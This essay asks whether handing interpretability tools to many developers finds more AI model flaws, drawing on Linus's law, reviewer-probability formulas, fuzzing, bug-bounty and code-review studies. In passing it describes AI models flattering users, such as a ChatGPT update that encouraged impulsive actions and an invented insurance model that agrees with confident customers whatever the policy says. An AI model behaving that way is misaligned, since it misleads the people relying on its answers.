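# Does Wider Access to Interpretability Tools Surface More Model Flaws?

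## The many-eyes claim and its extension to AI models

Linus's law, or the many-eyes claim, is that if enough people review a piece of software, they will quickly find almost every defect in it. A defect is any error in the software, and a vulnerability is a defect that an attacker can use. The claim comes from open-source software, whose developers publish the source code (the text that programmers write and read) so that anyone may inspect, change and share it. Since the late 1990s, programmers have used the claim to argue that open code is more reliable than code that only its owner can read, and often that it is safer too.

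People now make a similar argument about AI models. Several companies have begun to give away or sell interpretability tools, which turn a model's internal activity into something a person can read or change. If thousands of ordinary developers can look inside models, the argument goes, together they should notice faults that a few specialists miss. The original argument was more specific than its slogan, and how much of it applies to AI models depends on those specifics.

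### Raymond's argument

Eric Raymond, an American programmer, coined the slogan and named the law after Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) contrasted two ways of building software. In the cathedral style, a small group works in seclusion and releases a new version every six months or so. In the bazaar style, the project leader releases constantly and takes contributions from anyone. Raymond had long believed that the largest programs, including operating systems, needed the cathedral style, but Linux changed his mind. Torvalds sometimes released its kernel, the core of the system, more than once a day, and several thousand part-time programmers around the world helped him build it. Raymond then tested the bazaar style on his own project, the mail program fetchmail.

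Cathedral-builders assume that defects are deep, so a dedicated few must spend months hunting them before each release. Bazaar developers assume that most defects are shallow, or soon become so once a thousand people are working on every version. Raymond stated the bazaar assumption twice in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*. The careful version is that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly" and somebody will find the fix obvious. The short version is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." It is stronger because it replaces "almost every" with "all", and it leaves out that a shallow bug need only be easy for somebody and may be very hard for everyone else.

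In an early wording, Raymond wrote that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Torvalds disputed this, replying that the person who first pins down a problem is often not the person who understands and fixes it. He added that "finding it is the bigger challenge". Raymond accepted the correction, which treats finding a problem as a separate job from understanding and fixing it.

Raymond argues that having more people helps with debugging mainly because people differ. Each user stresses a program in slightly different ways, and each co-developer brings different habits and tools, so every newcomer raises the chance that someone's toolkit fits the problem. Raymond compared this to what he called the Delphi effect, the finding that the average opinion of many observers predicts better than the opinion of one observer picked at random. The comparison is loose, because averaging works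 by cancelling individual errors, whereas debugging needs only one person to be right and someone else to recognize it.

Raymond also had to answer an objection from Fred Brooks, whose book *The Mythical Man-Month* warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. Among N people there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs in a team of ten and 4,950 in a team of a hundred. In a chapter added in 2000 and included in the 2002 version of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond replied that in open-source projects a core of one to three developers receives reports from perhaps several hundred contributors, who hardly need to speak to each other. A core of three with a hundred reporters, each writing to one core member, has only 103 lines of communication. Debugging can therefore proceed in parallel, although every report still goes to one of the three core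 members.

The same chapter explains why it helps reviewers to see the source code. Users without it tend to report surface symptoms, leave out background they take for granted, and seldom include a reliable way to reproduce the problem. A user who reads the code can point to a line, or say under which conditions a variable overflows, and the developer can often find the cause at a glance.

For complex defects, Raymond went further and argued that many people of ordinary skill can beat a few people of much greater skill. One error can produce several symptoms, with several trails leading back to the cause, and the symptoms don't show which trail is shortest. As an invented example, suppose five trails take 1, 2, 8, 20 and 40 hours to follow. A lone developer who picks one at random needs 14.2 hours on average. Five people who each take a different trail need one hour, or five hours of work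 in total, because the first to find the cause tells the others to stop. This advantage depends on their taking different trails, since five people who all follow the 40-hour trail finish no sooner than one would. For simple defects that anyone can reproduce, Raymond conceded that skill and familiarity with the code still matter a great deal.

His main evidence was the Linux kernel. He argued that if the law were false, a system so complex, changed by so many people, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered defects. I think this is the weakest part of the case.

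Raymond also credited Torvalds with a rare instinct for avoiding bugs, which could explain the kernel's stability even if having many reviewers didn't help. A defect can also remain in a program for years without making it collapse, as the Heartbleed vulnerability later did for two years in the encryption library OpenSSL.

### Models, flaws and tools

Training, rather than a programmer, sets an AI model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in most language models) that determine how it turns an input into an output. A developer learns almost nothing by reading them, so a flaw in a model is harder to define than a defect in code. A model flaw is a tendency to behave in a way that the model's developer or users would reject if they knew of it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 podcast episode, gives an example. Someone who has had four drinks asks whether to drive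 the others home, since they have each had eight, and language models consistently answer yes. This behaviour is a flaw because people do not want it, even though no line of code is wrong. People therefore have to know what they want from a model before they can find its flaws.

How much a reviewer can see depends on the kind of access they have. A person who types questions into ChatGPT has black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs. OpenAI's engineers have white-box access to ChatGPT, which includes the weights and internal activity. Anyone can get white-box access to an open-weight model by downloading its weights. Two small open-weight models are Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b.

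White-box access is of little use without a way to interpret the model's internals. Many tools for doing this come from mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. One such tool draws an attribution graph, a partial diagram of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. Its potential users include non-specialist developers, who build or adapt AI models or products but have no training in interpretability research. An example is a web programmer who adapts Llama to answer a shop's email.

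### Why companies distribute the tools

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released software for making attribution graphs in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company wanted anyone to be able to build on its research, and cites a warning by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that understanding of AI lags far behind progress in capabilities. Users can trace the steps of a supported open-weight model, annotate and share the graphs, and test a hypothesis by changing an internal value and watching the output. Anthropic also published graphs it had not yet analysed and asked outsiders to help find interesting circuits, which are groups of internal parts that work together on a task.

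Part of Raymond's reasoning also applies to AI models. More people bring more varied prompts, and a shared graph lets them point to something specific, much as a line number does in code. But Anthropic did not mention finding flaws among its reasons. A circuit for multi-step reasoning may interest a researcher without being a flaw, so a community could discover many circuits and no flaws.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, draws the parallel with software much more directly. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, advertises Silico, a platform on which an AI agent plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The company promises to help teams diagnose failures before they occur in use. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, told The Cognitive Revolution that Silico began as an internal tool. He thought that hardly anyone outside Goodfire and Anthropic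 had been able to study and train models of more than a trillion weights in this way, and he wanted to give others that ability. He also hoped that more people would build models and that control over AI would become less concentrated. A subscription costs $1,000 a month, which is far less than Goodfire's research contracts, some of which run to seven figures, but still much more than a free download.

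In the drink-driving example, the tool helped diagnose a flaw that was already on record. Transluce, an AI research organisation, had collected the strange answer in a dataset of odd model responses. A Goodfire researcher then traced it to a single neuron, one small unit of the network, whose activity rose with the number of drinks but not steeply enough. Turning the neuron up corrected the answer without side effects. This closely matches Torvalds's division of labour, in which one party notices the symptom and another explains it. Balsam compared a model to an old code base that researchers have become good at reading but cannot yet reorganise, which casts some doubt on the second half of Raymond's claim, that the fix will be obvious.

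Goodfire's best-known example is an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* blames black-box testing, which gave OpenAI little insight into what the update had changed inside the model. This is a fair argument for examining a model's internals before release. But large numbers of users exposed the problem without interpretability tools, so the episode supports the many-eyes claim for black-box access at least as well as it supports distributing tools.

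OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, describes a policy closer to the cathedral model. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure on-site environment. This policy relies on a few chosen groups with privileged access to find flaws, rather than on thousands of developers with a downloaded tool, but a company can do both.

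### From access to a confirmed flaw

Five steps have to succeed before an interpretability tool leads to a confirmed flaw: access, looking, recognising, reporting and confirming. Petra, an invented developer, represents the people the many-eyes argument relies on. She works for a small insurance broker and further trains an open-weight model on the firm's old emails so that it can answer customers. The model has a flaw she doesn't know about. When a customer confidently says that a policy covers some damage, the model agrees, whatever the policy says.

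Petra has the model's weights and can download a tool, so she has access if the tool works on her altered version of the model. If she had rented a closed model over the internet, she could not have gone any further. Next she has to look in the right place. She tries forty neutral questions, such as whether a policy covers a burst pipe, and the model answers them correctly. The flaw appears only when the customer asserts something false, which she has no particular reason to test. She also has a deadline on Friday, so she may never open the tool.

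Suppose she does try such a prompt, and the graph links the answer to internal activity associated with agreement and courtesy. Petra may well take this for good manners, since the old emails are full of them. To recognise a flaw, she must know that the policy excludes the damage and see that courtesy, rather than the policy's terms, produced the answer. She can also make a false finding by mistaking a harmless oddity for a flaw.

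Then she has to tell someone, and it is not obvious whom, because one company trained the original model, her employer supplied the emails, and a third party made the tool. The easiest option is to instruct her own system to check the policy first. That may solve the broker's problem, but nobody else who uses the model learns about it. If she does report it, the recipient still has to reproduce the behaviour, work out whether the original model or Petra's emails caused it, and check that the report is not a duplicate before the flaw is confirmed.

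It helps to write the chance that one developer gets one flaw through all five steps as a product:

p = a × l × r × s × c

Here a is the chance of having access, l of looking in the right place, r of recognising the flaw, s of sending a report and c of having it confirmed, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. If every factor is one half, p is 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Making access certain doubles that to 1/16. A good tool may also raise l and r by suggesting where to look or making a flaw easier to see. But if nobody in the group can interpret the output, r is zero and so is p, however many people receive the tool.

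Raymond's contributors were in a much better position than Petra. He noted in *Release Early, Release Often* that they selected themselves by caring enough to use the program, learn how it worked, look for a solution and produce a plausible fix. They had already completed most of these steps by the time anyone counted them as contributors. A company that distributes a tool widely can count downloads or subscriptions, but these are a poor measure of how many users have got past the first step.

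### Three questions about more reviewers

People who say that more reviewers find more flaws may mean that the total number of confirmed flaws rises, that each reviewer finds more, or that somebody finds the serious ones. If ten reviewers confirm ten different flaws in a model and a hundred reviewers confirm twenty-five, the total has risen but the average per reviewer has fallen from one to a quarter. If all twenty-five concern clumsy phrasing, the larger group may still have missed a serious flaw, such as dangerous advice about medicines.

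Brooks's remark that "More users find more bugs", which Raymond quoted with approval, concerns only the total number of bugs found. The number found per reviewer matters to whoever pays for the reviewers' time, and to the small core of people who must read their reports. Under Linus's law, a crowd finds almost every defect, which makes it likely to find the serious ones but does not guarantee it. A crowd that finds 99 defects out of 100 satisfies the law even if an attacker will use the one it missed.

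## How the number of defects found grows with the number of reviewers

More reviewers usually find more defects in a program, but each additional reviewer finds fewer new ones than the last because earlier reviewers have already found the easy defects. How fast the gains shrink depends on how hard the remaining defects are to find.

### A formula for independent reviewers

Suppose that any one reviewer finds defect i with probability pᵢ. This covers the first three of the five steps (access, looking and recognising), since reporting and confirming come afterwards. The reviewer misses the defect with probability 1 − pᵢ. If n reviewers work independently, so that one person's miss makes nobody else's more likely, they all miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. At least one of them finds it with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the defects gives the expected number of distinct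 defects that the group finds:

D(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A hypothetical program has ten defects. Five are easy to find, and a reviewer has a 0.3 chance of finding each of them. Three are moderate, with a chance of 0.03 each, and two are hard, with a chance of 0.001 each.

| Reviewers | Easy defects found (of 5) | Moderate (of 3) | Hard (of 2) | Total (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 1.6 |
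| 10 | 4.86 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 5.00 | 2.86 | 0.19 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.26 | 9.3 |

Ten reviewers find nearly all the easy defects and little else. Another ninety add 2.4 defects, and nine hundred more add only 1.2. A thousand reviewers find 93 per cent of the defects, which fits Raymond's "almost every problem" fairly well, but they have only a 40 per cent chance of finding both hard defects.

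For hard defects, raising p can help far more than raising n. Suppose an expert has a 0.05 chance of finding a particular hard defect, while a novice's chance is still 0.001. Ten experts find it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. Matching them takes about 513 novices, since 0.999⁵¹³ ≈ 0.95¹⁰. Each expert is therefore worth about 51 novices for this defect, though perhaps little more than one for an easy defect.

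If novices cannot recognise the defect at all, no number of them can match one expert, because the probability that at least one of n novices finds it, 1 − (1 − 0)ⁿ, is zero for every n.

### How well the curve fits usability evaluators

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted a simpler version of this formula to real data. A usability problem is anything in an interface that makes it hard to use. They took eleven studies, five of which observed users at work and six of which asked evaluators to judge an interface against established design principles. Instead of a separate pᵢ for each problem, they used one average chance, λ, and a total number of problems, N:

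Found(n) = N[1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ]

The curve fitted well for groups of up to fifteen people. On average, λ was 0.31 and N was 41, so one person finds about 13 problems, five find about 35, and ten find about 40.

Nielsen and Landauer also used the curve to decide when to stop adding evaluators. For a medium-large project, they assumed that each evaluator costs $600 and each problem found is worth $15,000. The benefit minus the cost is then largest with 16 evaluators. The sixteenth adds only about a twentieth of a problem, but that is worth about $730, which is more than the $600 cost. The seventeenth adds only about $500. The ratio of benefits to costs is highest with about four evaluators.

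A single average is a poor guide to rare problems, though, because easy defects raise it. In the ten-defect example, the average chance that a reviewer finds a given defect is about 0.16. With that average, Nielsen and Landauer's formula gives 8.2 defects for ten reviewers, but the correct figure is 5.7. Nielsen and Landauer's study of an office software suite also had many rare problems. Fifteen users encountered 145 problems in total, but more than half of these (76) affected only one user each. The fitted curve put N at 166, so about 21 problems remained undiscovered.

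Their data on a telephone banking system bear most directly on whether a crowd of non-specialists can replace experts. Three separate groups evaluated the system. λ was 0.21 for 31 non-specialists, 0.38 for 19 usability specialists, and 0.58 for 14 specialists who also knew this kind of interface. The fitted curve levelled off at 12 problems for the non-specialists and at 16 for both specialist groups. On these curves, two evaluators from the most expert group find about 13 problems, more than any number of non-specialists would. The difference of four problems between the two limits is only an estimate from small groups, and a far larger crowd of non-specialists might have found some of those four. But we would expect such a difference if the non-specialists' p for those problems was close to zero.

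### The cost of the next bug

The effect of a thousandfold increase in reviewers is hard to study with people but easier to study with automated testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs. They analysed the results with the formula for D(n), with n counting test inputs instead of reviewers. They rescaled the timings as if one machine worked thousands of times faster, rather than running thousands of machines. This leaves out any time lost to coordination, so their results are optimistic.

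Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs. On one set of test programs, 512 machines would take less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that one machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Finding more bugs in the same time was harder, because each further bug required multiplying the number of machines, perhaps by two, rather than adding a fixed number. If ten machines find a certain number of bugs and each further bug requires twice as many machines, finding five more bugs takes 320 machines and finding ten more takes 10,240. Two known vulnerabilities, in the software libraries harfbuzz and lcms, were never found, however many machines were used.

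The reason is that a bug with chance p of turning up per input typically takes about 1/p inputs to find. If each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before it, the number of inputs needed doubles each time. Böhme and Falk's data looked much like simulations with this sort of distribution, where a few bugs are very common and a great many are very rare. The rule does not hold if all the bugs are equally easy to find, or if only one is left.

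This result is too pessimistic for reviewers who differ from one another. A second machine running the same fuzzer misses the same kinds of defects as the first, but a new person may easily find a defect that is nearly impossible for everyone else to find, as Raymond argued. The result applies much better to a thousand developers who install the same tool and try the same kinds of prompt.

Security practitioners who discussed the results with Böhme and Falk mostly wanted better fuzzers rather than more machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, pointed out that better ways of generating inputs and using feedback "can reduce the cost by orders of magnitude", which means raising p instead of n. Sharing discoveries also helps. In a preliminary experiment, 32 fuzzers that learned from their own results but did not share them did little better than 32 fuzzers that learned nothing.

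### Shared blind spots

The formula assumes that reviewers miss defects independently, but people with the same training, habits or tools tend to miss the same ones. Suppose there is a probability b that a given defect lies in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, so that none of them can find it. Otherwise, each finds it independently with probability p. The chance that the group finds it is then

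(1 − b)[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

The part in square brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so the whole expression cannot exceed 1 − b. If b is 0.2 and p is 0.3, going from ten reviewers to a hundred raises the probability of finding the defect only from 0.78 to 0.80.

Testing reviewers one at a time does not reveal this ceiling. Each reviewer finds 24 per cent of such defects, since 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Someone who measured that rate and assumed that reviewers find defects independently of one another would expect ten reviewers to find 94 per cent and a hundred to find nearly all of them.

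Reviewers who use the same tool with the same default settings can easily share a blind spot. For example, an interpretability tool might draw only the strongest links between parts of a model, because a diagram with all of them would be unreadable. A flaw that depends on many weak links then won't appear unless a reviewer changes the setting, and most probably never will. The sample prompts that come with a tool can have the same effect. If they are all polite, neutral questions, a thousand developers like Petra may start with them and never discover that the model gives way to confident customers. The ceiling would also apply to AI auditors that all run on the same underlying model.

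A second tool may help more than another thousand users of the first. If each tool independently has a 20 per cent chance of missing a given defect, both miss it 4 per cent of the time, so the maximum chance of finding it rises from 80 to 96 per cent. In practice, two tools built on the same method will share some blind spots, so the gain will be smaller.

Data from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, suggest that bringing in different people can have a similar benefit. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi et al., 2021) examined 21,422 security reports and found that outsiders reported significantly different kinds of vulnerability from Google's own staff. Reviewers still rediscovered one another's findings at a non-negligible rate. The vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited differed from those that either group reported. This may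 be partly because attackers have most use for vulnerabilities that defenders have not yet fixed. Even so, a large number of reports from both groups is weak evidence that they have found what an attacker would find.

### Estimating how many defects remain

Nobody can observe directly how many defects a group has missed, but the overlap between reviewers gives a clue. Biologists have long used a method called capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later see how many of a second catch carry marks. In software inspection, one inspector's list of defects serves as the first catch and another's as the second. If they find n₁ and n₂ defects, with m in common, the simplest estimate of the total is

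N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one inspector finds 12 defects and another finds 10, 6 of which the first had also found. The second inspector found half of the first one's defects, so presumably found half of all defects, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested how well such estimates work. They used eight requirements documents, which describe what software should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects, and six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had read it. The researchers grouped these readers into teams of different sizes, estimated the number of defects from each team's results and compared each estimate with the known number.

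The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough for practical use, and with three, even one of the better methods typically underestimated by 27 per cent. With four or more inspectors, methods that allow for some defects being harder to find than others did best, and Briand and colleagues recommended one of these.

Differences in how hard defects are to find explain much of the shortfall. Scaled up to a hundred defects, the earlier example has 50 easy, 30 moderate and 20 hard ones. Two reviewers each find about 15.9 defects, of which they share about 4.5, nearly all easy. The simple formula then gives a total of about 56, which is about 44 too low.

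A shared blind spot makes this worse, because the overlap between reports can't reveal a defect that nobody can see. If two developers use the same interpretability tool and report the same ten flaws, the formula gives a total of ten, which implies that none remain. But the developers may have agreed only because the tool showed them both the same flaws.

Another approach is to plant defects and count how many the reviewers find. If they find 80 per cent of the planted defects, they have presumably found about 80 per cent of the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite John Musa and co-authors, who objected that planted defects are much easier to find than natural ones. The same objection applies to experiments that plant flaws in AI models.

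### False findings

The calculations so far have assumed that every report is correct, but reviewers also make false findings. True discoveries level off because a program has a limited number of defects. False findings may keep growing with the number of reviewers, since there are almost endless ways to be wrong about a program. Suppose that, on average, half of the reviewers of the ten-defect program report one false finding each, and that these are all different. Ten reviewers then produce 5 false findings, a hundred produce 50 and a thousand produce 500.

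With duplicate reports merged, the list from ten reviewers contains 5.7 real defects and 5 false ones, so 53 per cent of its entries are real. That share falls to 14 per cent for a hundred reviewers and 1.8 per cent for a thousand. The thousand reviewers find more real defects, but someone has to pick those nine out of more than five hundred entries.

Duplicates make this easier for some defects. A thousand reviewers send in about 300 separate reports of each easy defect, and the recipient can reasonably start with those. But the hard defects, which take a large crowd to find, get only one report each on average, so they look just like the 500 false findings, which also get one report each.

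The number of false findings would grow more slowly if reviewers tended to make the same mistakes. But if a tool's output is easy to misread in a particular way, hundreds of users may report the same nonexistent flaw, and their agreement will make it look well supported.

Sometimes very few reports are useful. According to *On Bounties and Boffins*, a summary by the security company Trail of Bits of research by Ryan Ellis and colleagues, only 4 to 5 per cent of the bugs submitted to the public bounty programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. A large crowd can therefore require a lot of triage, the sorting of incoming reports. The bugs that did not qualify included duplicates and trivial bugs, so this figure does not give the rate of false findings.

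### What bounty programmes add

Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for valid reports of vulnerabilities, so they are one of the most direct tests of Raymond's claim. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Thomas Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, which hosts them for other organisations. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly, and that rewards do not rise fast enough to compensate. Each researcher can therefore expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one programme.

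Maillart and colleagues still thought that organisations should recruit many researchers, because each brings different skills and a different way of thinking. In the formula, each researcher has their own set of pᵢ. A researcher soon finds the bugs for which their p is high, while a newcomer may have a high p for bugs that the first would hardly ever find. This is a better argument for a large crowd than numbers alone, but it only holds if the newcomers think differently or have different skills.

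HackerOne advertised that more than 300,000 people had signed up, but Trail of Bits pointed out that this figure includes abandoned accounts and people who never find a bug. In the data from HackerOne and Facebook that Ellis and colleagues analysed, the 7 per cent of participants with ten or more bugs earned 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39 per cent. Skill probably explains part of this, and the time each person put in may also explain part of it.

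Maillart and colleagues found that as yields fall, researchers have a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs are still plentiful. An older programme can therefore lose reviewers when its remaining bugs are hard to find and it needs the most people. If reviewers of AI models followed the same incentive, they would concentrate on each new release and neglect older models that many people still use.

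## Reviewer skill: what studies of code review found

One reviewer with a good chance of finding a hard defect can be worth dozens with a poor chance. Software researchers have used experiments and the records of large open-source projects to study what improves a reviewer's chances. Most studied code review, in which other programmers read a proposed change before it becomes part of the program, and most counted only vulnerabilities rather than all defects. Their results suggest that years of experience matter less than whether a reviewer knows the kind of flaw and is looking for it.

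### Files that many developers changed

Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, tested Linus's law on the kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, a commercial version of Linux. They counted how many developers had changed each file before release, then checked which files later needed a fix for a vulnerability. Files without known vulnerabilities had fewer developers than files with them, the opposite of what we would expect if having more developers made code safer. If at least nine developers had changed a file, it was 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as a file with fewer developers.

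A year later, Meneely and Williams added 18 months of newly discovered kernel vulnerabilities and two more projects. These were PHP, a programming language for websites, and Wireshark, a program that records and analyses network traffic. In all three projects, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times more likely to have a vulnerability. Meneely (2011), in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the underlying figures:

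| Project | Developers | Files studied | Vulnerable files | Average developers per vulnerable file | Average developers per other file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 557 | 10,454 | 284 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| PHP | 84 | 776 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Wireshark | 19 | 2,541 | 67 | 6 | 3 |

In the updated kernel data, 44.4 per cent of the small group of files with nine or more developers had a vulnerability, compared with 2.9 per cent of the rest. But this group accounted for only 9.5 per cent of the vulnerable files, or about 27 out of 284.

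Another of Meneely's measures fitted Linus's law better. Files were more often vulnerable when the developers who changed them came from groups that otherwise had little to do with each other. Meneely argued that such groups should work together more to gain from each other's perspectives. He also conjectured that each project has an ideal number of developers, and that having too few is as much of a problem as having too many, though nobody had yet looked for the lower limit.

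All these figures count people who changed a file, and every change can introduce a flaw as well as remove one. Vulnerable kernel files had gone through 14.2 changes on average, compared with 4.0 for the others. Newcomers' changes seem especially risky. *When a Patch Goes Bad* (Meneely, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2013) traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes that had helped cause them. A change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to that code.

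However, Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011), in *Does Adding Manpower Also Affect Quality?*, followed a Cisco networking product for five years and found that larger teams and steady growth tended to precede better quality. Quality tended to be worse after growth accelerated. Perhaps newcomers to a steadily growing team have time to learn the code.

A developer who only inspects a model with an interpretability tool cannot add a flaw to it, so the risk from extra authors does not apply. The kernel results are more relevant to letting many people retrain a shared model than to letting many people inspect it.

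### Why heavily reviewed files have more vulnerabilities

Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Investigation of Socio-technical Code Review Metrics and Security Vulnerabilities*, analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium and 667 vulnerabilities discovered after release. Files with more reviewers were more likely to have a vulnerability, even after the researchers accounted for file size. Files were less likely to have one if their reviewers had previously taken part in reviews of vulnerability fixes.

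The extra reviewers may still have made their files safer. Developers are likely to ask more people to review complicated or sensitive files, which are more likely to have vulnerabilities in the first place. This confounding can reverse the apparent effect of review.

Suppose a project has 100 intricate files and 900 simple ones. With few reviewers, 20 per cent of the intricate files and 2 per cent of the simple ones end up with a vulnerability. Having many reviewers halves both rates. The project gives many reviewers to 80 intricate files and 100 simple ones. Of these 180 files, 8 intricate ones and 1 simple one end up vulnerable, or 5 per cent. Of the other 820, 4 intricate ones and 16 simple ones end up vulnerable, or 2.4 per cent. The heavily reviewed files are about twice as likely to be vulnerable, even though the extra reviewers halved each file's risk.

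Comparing files of similar length removes part of this problem, because a file of 2,000 lines has more room for flaws than a file of 200 and probably needs more reviewers. But two files of 200 lines can carry very different risks if one decodes images from unknown websites and the other draws a settings menu. They may also differ in how often developers change them and how much they interest attackers. If all the files in the invented project were the same length, accounting for size would make no difference.

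Researchers also can't count vulnerabilities that nobody has found. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) cites studies in which popular open-source packages often had more reported vulnerabilities than less popular ones. Attackers and defenders both have more reason to examine a popular package. A higher count may therefore result from more people looking, as Linus's law predicts.

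Favato, Ishitani and colleagues (2019), in *Linus's Law*, avoided this problem by using static analysis tools, which check code without running it and report the same flaws in a file however many people have read it. In seven popular Java projects, files with more developers tended to have more flaws. In almost a hundred Python projects, the researchers saw no correlation between the number of developers and the number of flaws. They concluded that they had found no evidence for the law, despite the paper's subtitle, "More Eyes Fewer Flaws".

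The Python result is also evidence against the opposite view, that larger crowds regularly go with worse code. But the study's measure of crowd size was crude. Favato and colleagues estimated the number of developers from the number of forks, or copies of a project, and someone can copy a project without reading it closely. Static analysis tools also miss many of the subtle flaws that a project might want human reviewers to find.

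Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, cite several studies in which more reviews and more reviewers had a positive effect on security. They also cite Thompson and Wagner, who studied more than three thousand open-source projects and concluded that code review reduces security bugs. That conclusion is compatible with the Chromium result, since a project can benefit from code review even if its riskiest files have both the most reviewers and the most vulnerabilities.

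Confounding is less of a worry for the finding about reviewers with security experience. A project would presumably send these reviewers its riskier files, which should make their results look worse, yet the files they reviewed had fewer vulnerabilities. There could also be other explanations; for example, these reviewers may have worked with unusually careful programmers.

### Reviews that caught a vulnerability and reviews that missed one

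*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared two sets of reviews from Chromium OS, the open-source version of Google's laptop operating system. In 516 reviews, a reviewer spotted a vulnerability. In another 374, the reviewers approved a change that contributed to a vulnerability found later. Every change in both sets contained something to find, so the comparison avoids the problem that risky files have more vulnerabilities to begin with.

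The researchers reported their results as odds ratios. The odds of catching a vulnerability are the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it. An odds ratio is the odds in one situation divided by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. For each additional reviewer, the ratio was 1.04, which was not statistically significant.

Reviewers who had done more reviews in total were slightly less likely to catch the vulnerability (odds ratio 0.99 for each additional past review), and the effect could add up, since some people had done several hundred. The researchers could not separate the effect of reviewing experience from that of coding experience because the two were too closely correlated. But reviewers were more likely to catch the vulnerability if they had taken part in a larger share of the earlier reviews of the same file (odds ratio 1.83). Paul and colleagues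 suggested that frequent reviewers may be tired or rushed, or that finding vulnerabilities may take skills that ordinary reviewing does not teach.

Reviewers also had 4.55 times the odds of catching a vulnerability when the change was a bug fix. Paul and colleagues thought reviewers might be more cautious with such changes, and proposed labelling other risky changes to draw attention to them.

How often reviewers caught a vulnerability depended heavily on its type. They caught all 53 uses of functions that programmers know to be dangerous, which can be spotted by the function's name alone. They caught only 9 of 81 failures to check input properly, and only 3 of 65 cases in which a program kept using something, such as a block of memory, after giving it up. Spotting this last type often means following the code through several other places.

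Some of this contrast may come from how the researchers collected the data. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 keywords, including "strcpy", the name of one of the dangerous functions. The search would have missed any comment that described a vulnerability without using a keyword. The vulnerabilities that reviewers missed came from a separate database of bugs. The figures are therefore better evidence of which types are harder to spot than of how often reviewers spot each one.

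### Experiments with known vulnerabilities

In an experiment, researchers can give everyone the same code and know in advance which flaws it contains. In a 2013 study, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and developers with more experience were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Braz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that manual review is not very effective.

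The 30 developers may still have found all seven vulnerabilities between them. But those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, which is a bigger problem for the many-eyes claim. Some of them may have been less cautious about what they reported. A developer who reports every suspicious line will usually report more real vulnerabilities than one who reports only near-certainties, even if both understand the code equally well. A company that picks reviewers by how many real flaws they have found may therefore get more false findings too.

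In a 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues gave 146 participants, mostly professional developers, a program for managing employees' holidays. The code had one of two vulnerabilities, both caused by a failure to check input. For 80 participants, it was SQL injection, a common textbook example in which an attacker slips a database command into an ordinary input field. The other 66 had a less familiar vulnerability. The program let employees buy extra days off without checking that the number was positive, so someone who bought minus five days would be paid for them.

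Of the participants whose code contained the textbook vulnerability, 52 (65 per cent) found it, compared with 14 (21 per cent) of those with the unfamiliar one. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time 13 of the remaining 28 found the textbook vulnerability, but only 7 of the remaining 52 found the unfamiliar one. In eight answers, people who missed the negative number mistook an ordinary bug in the same code for the vulnerability.

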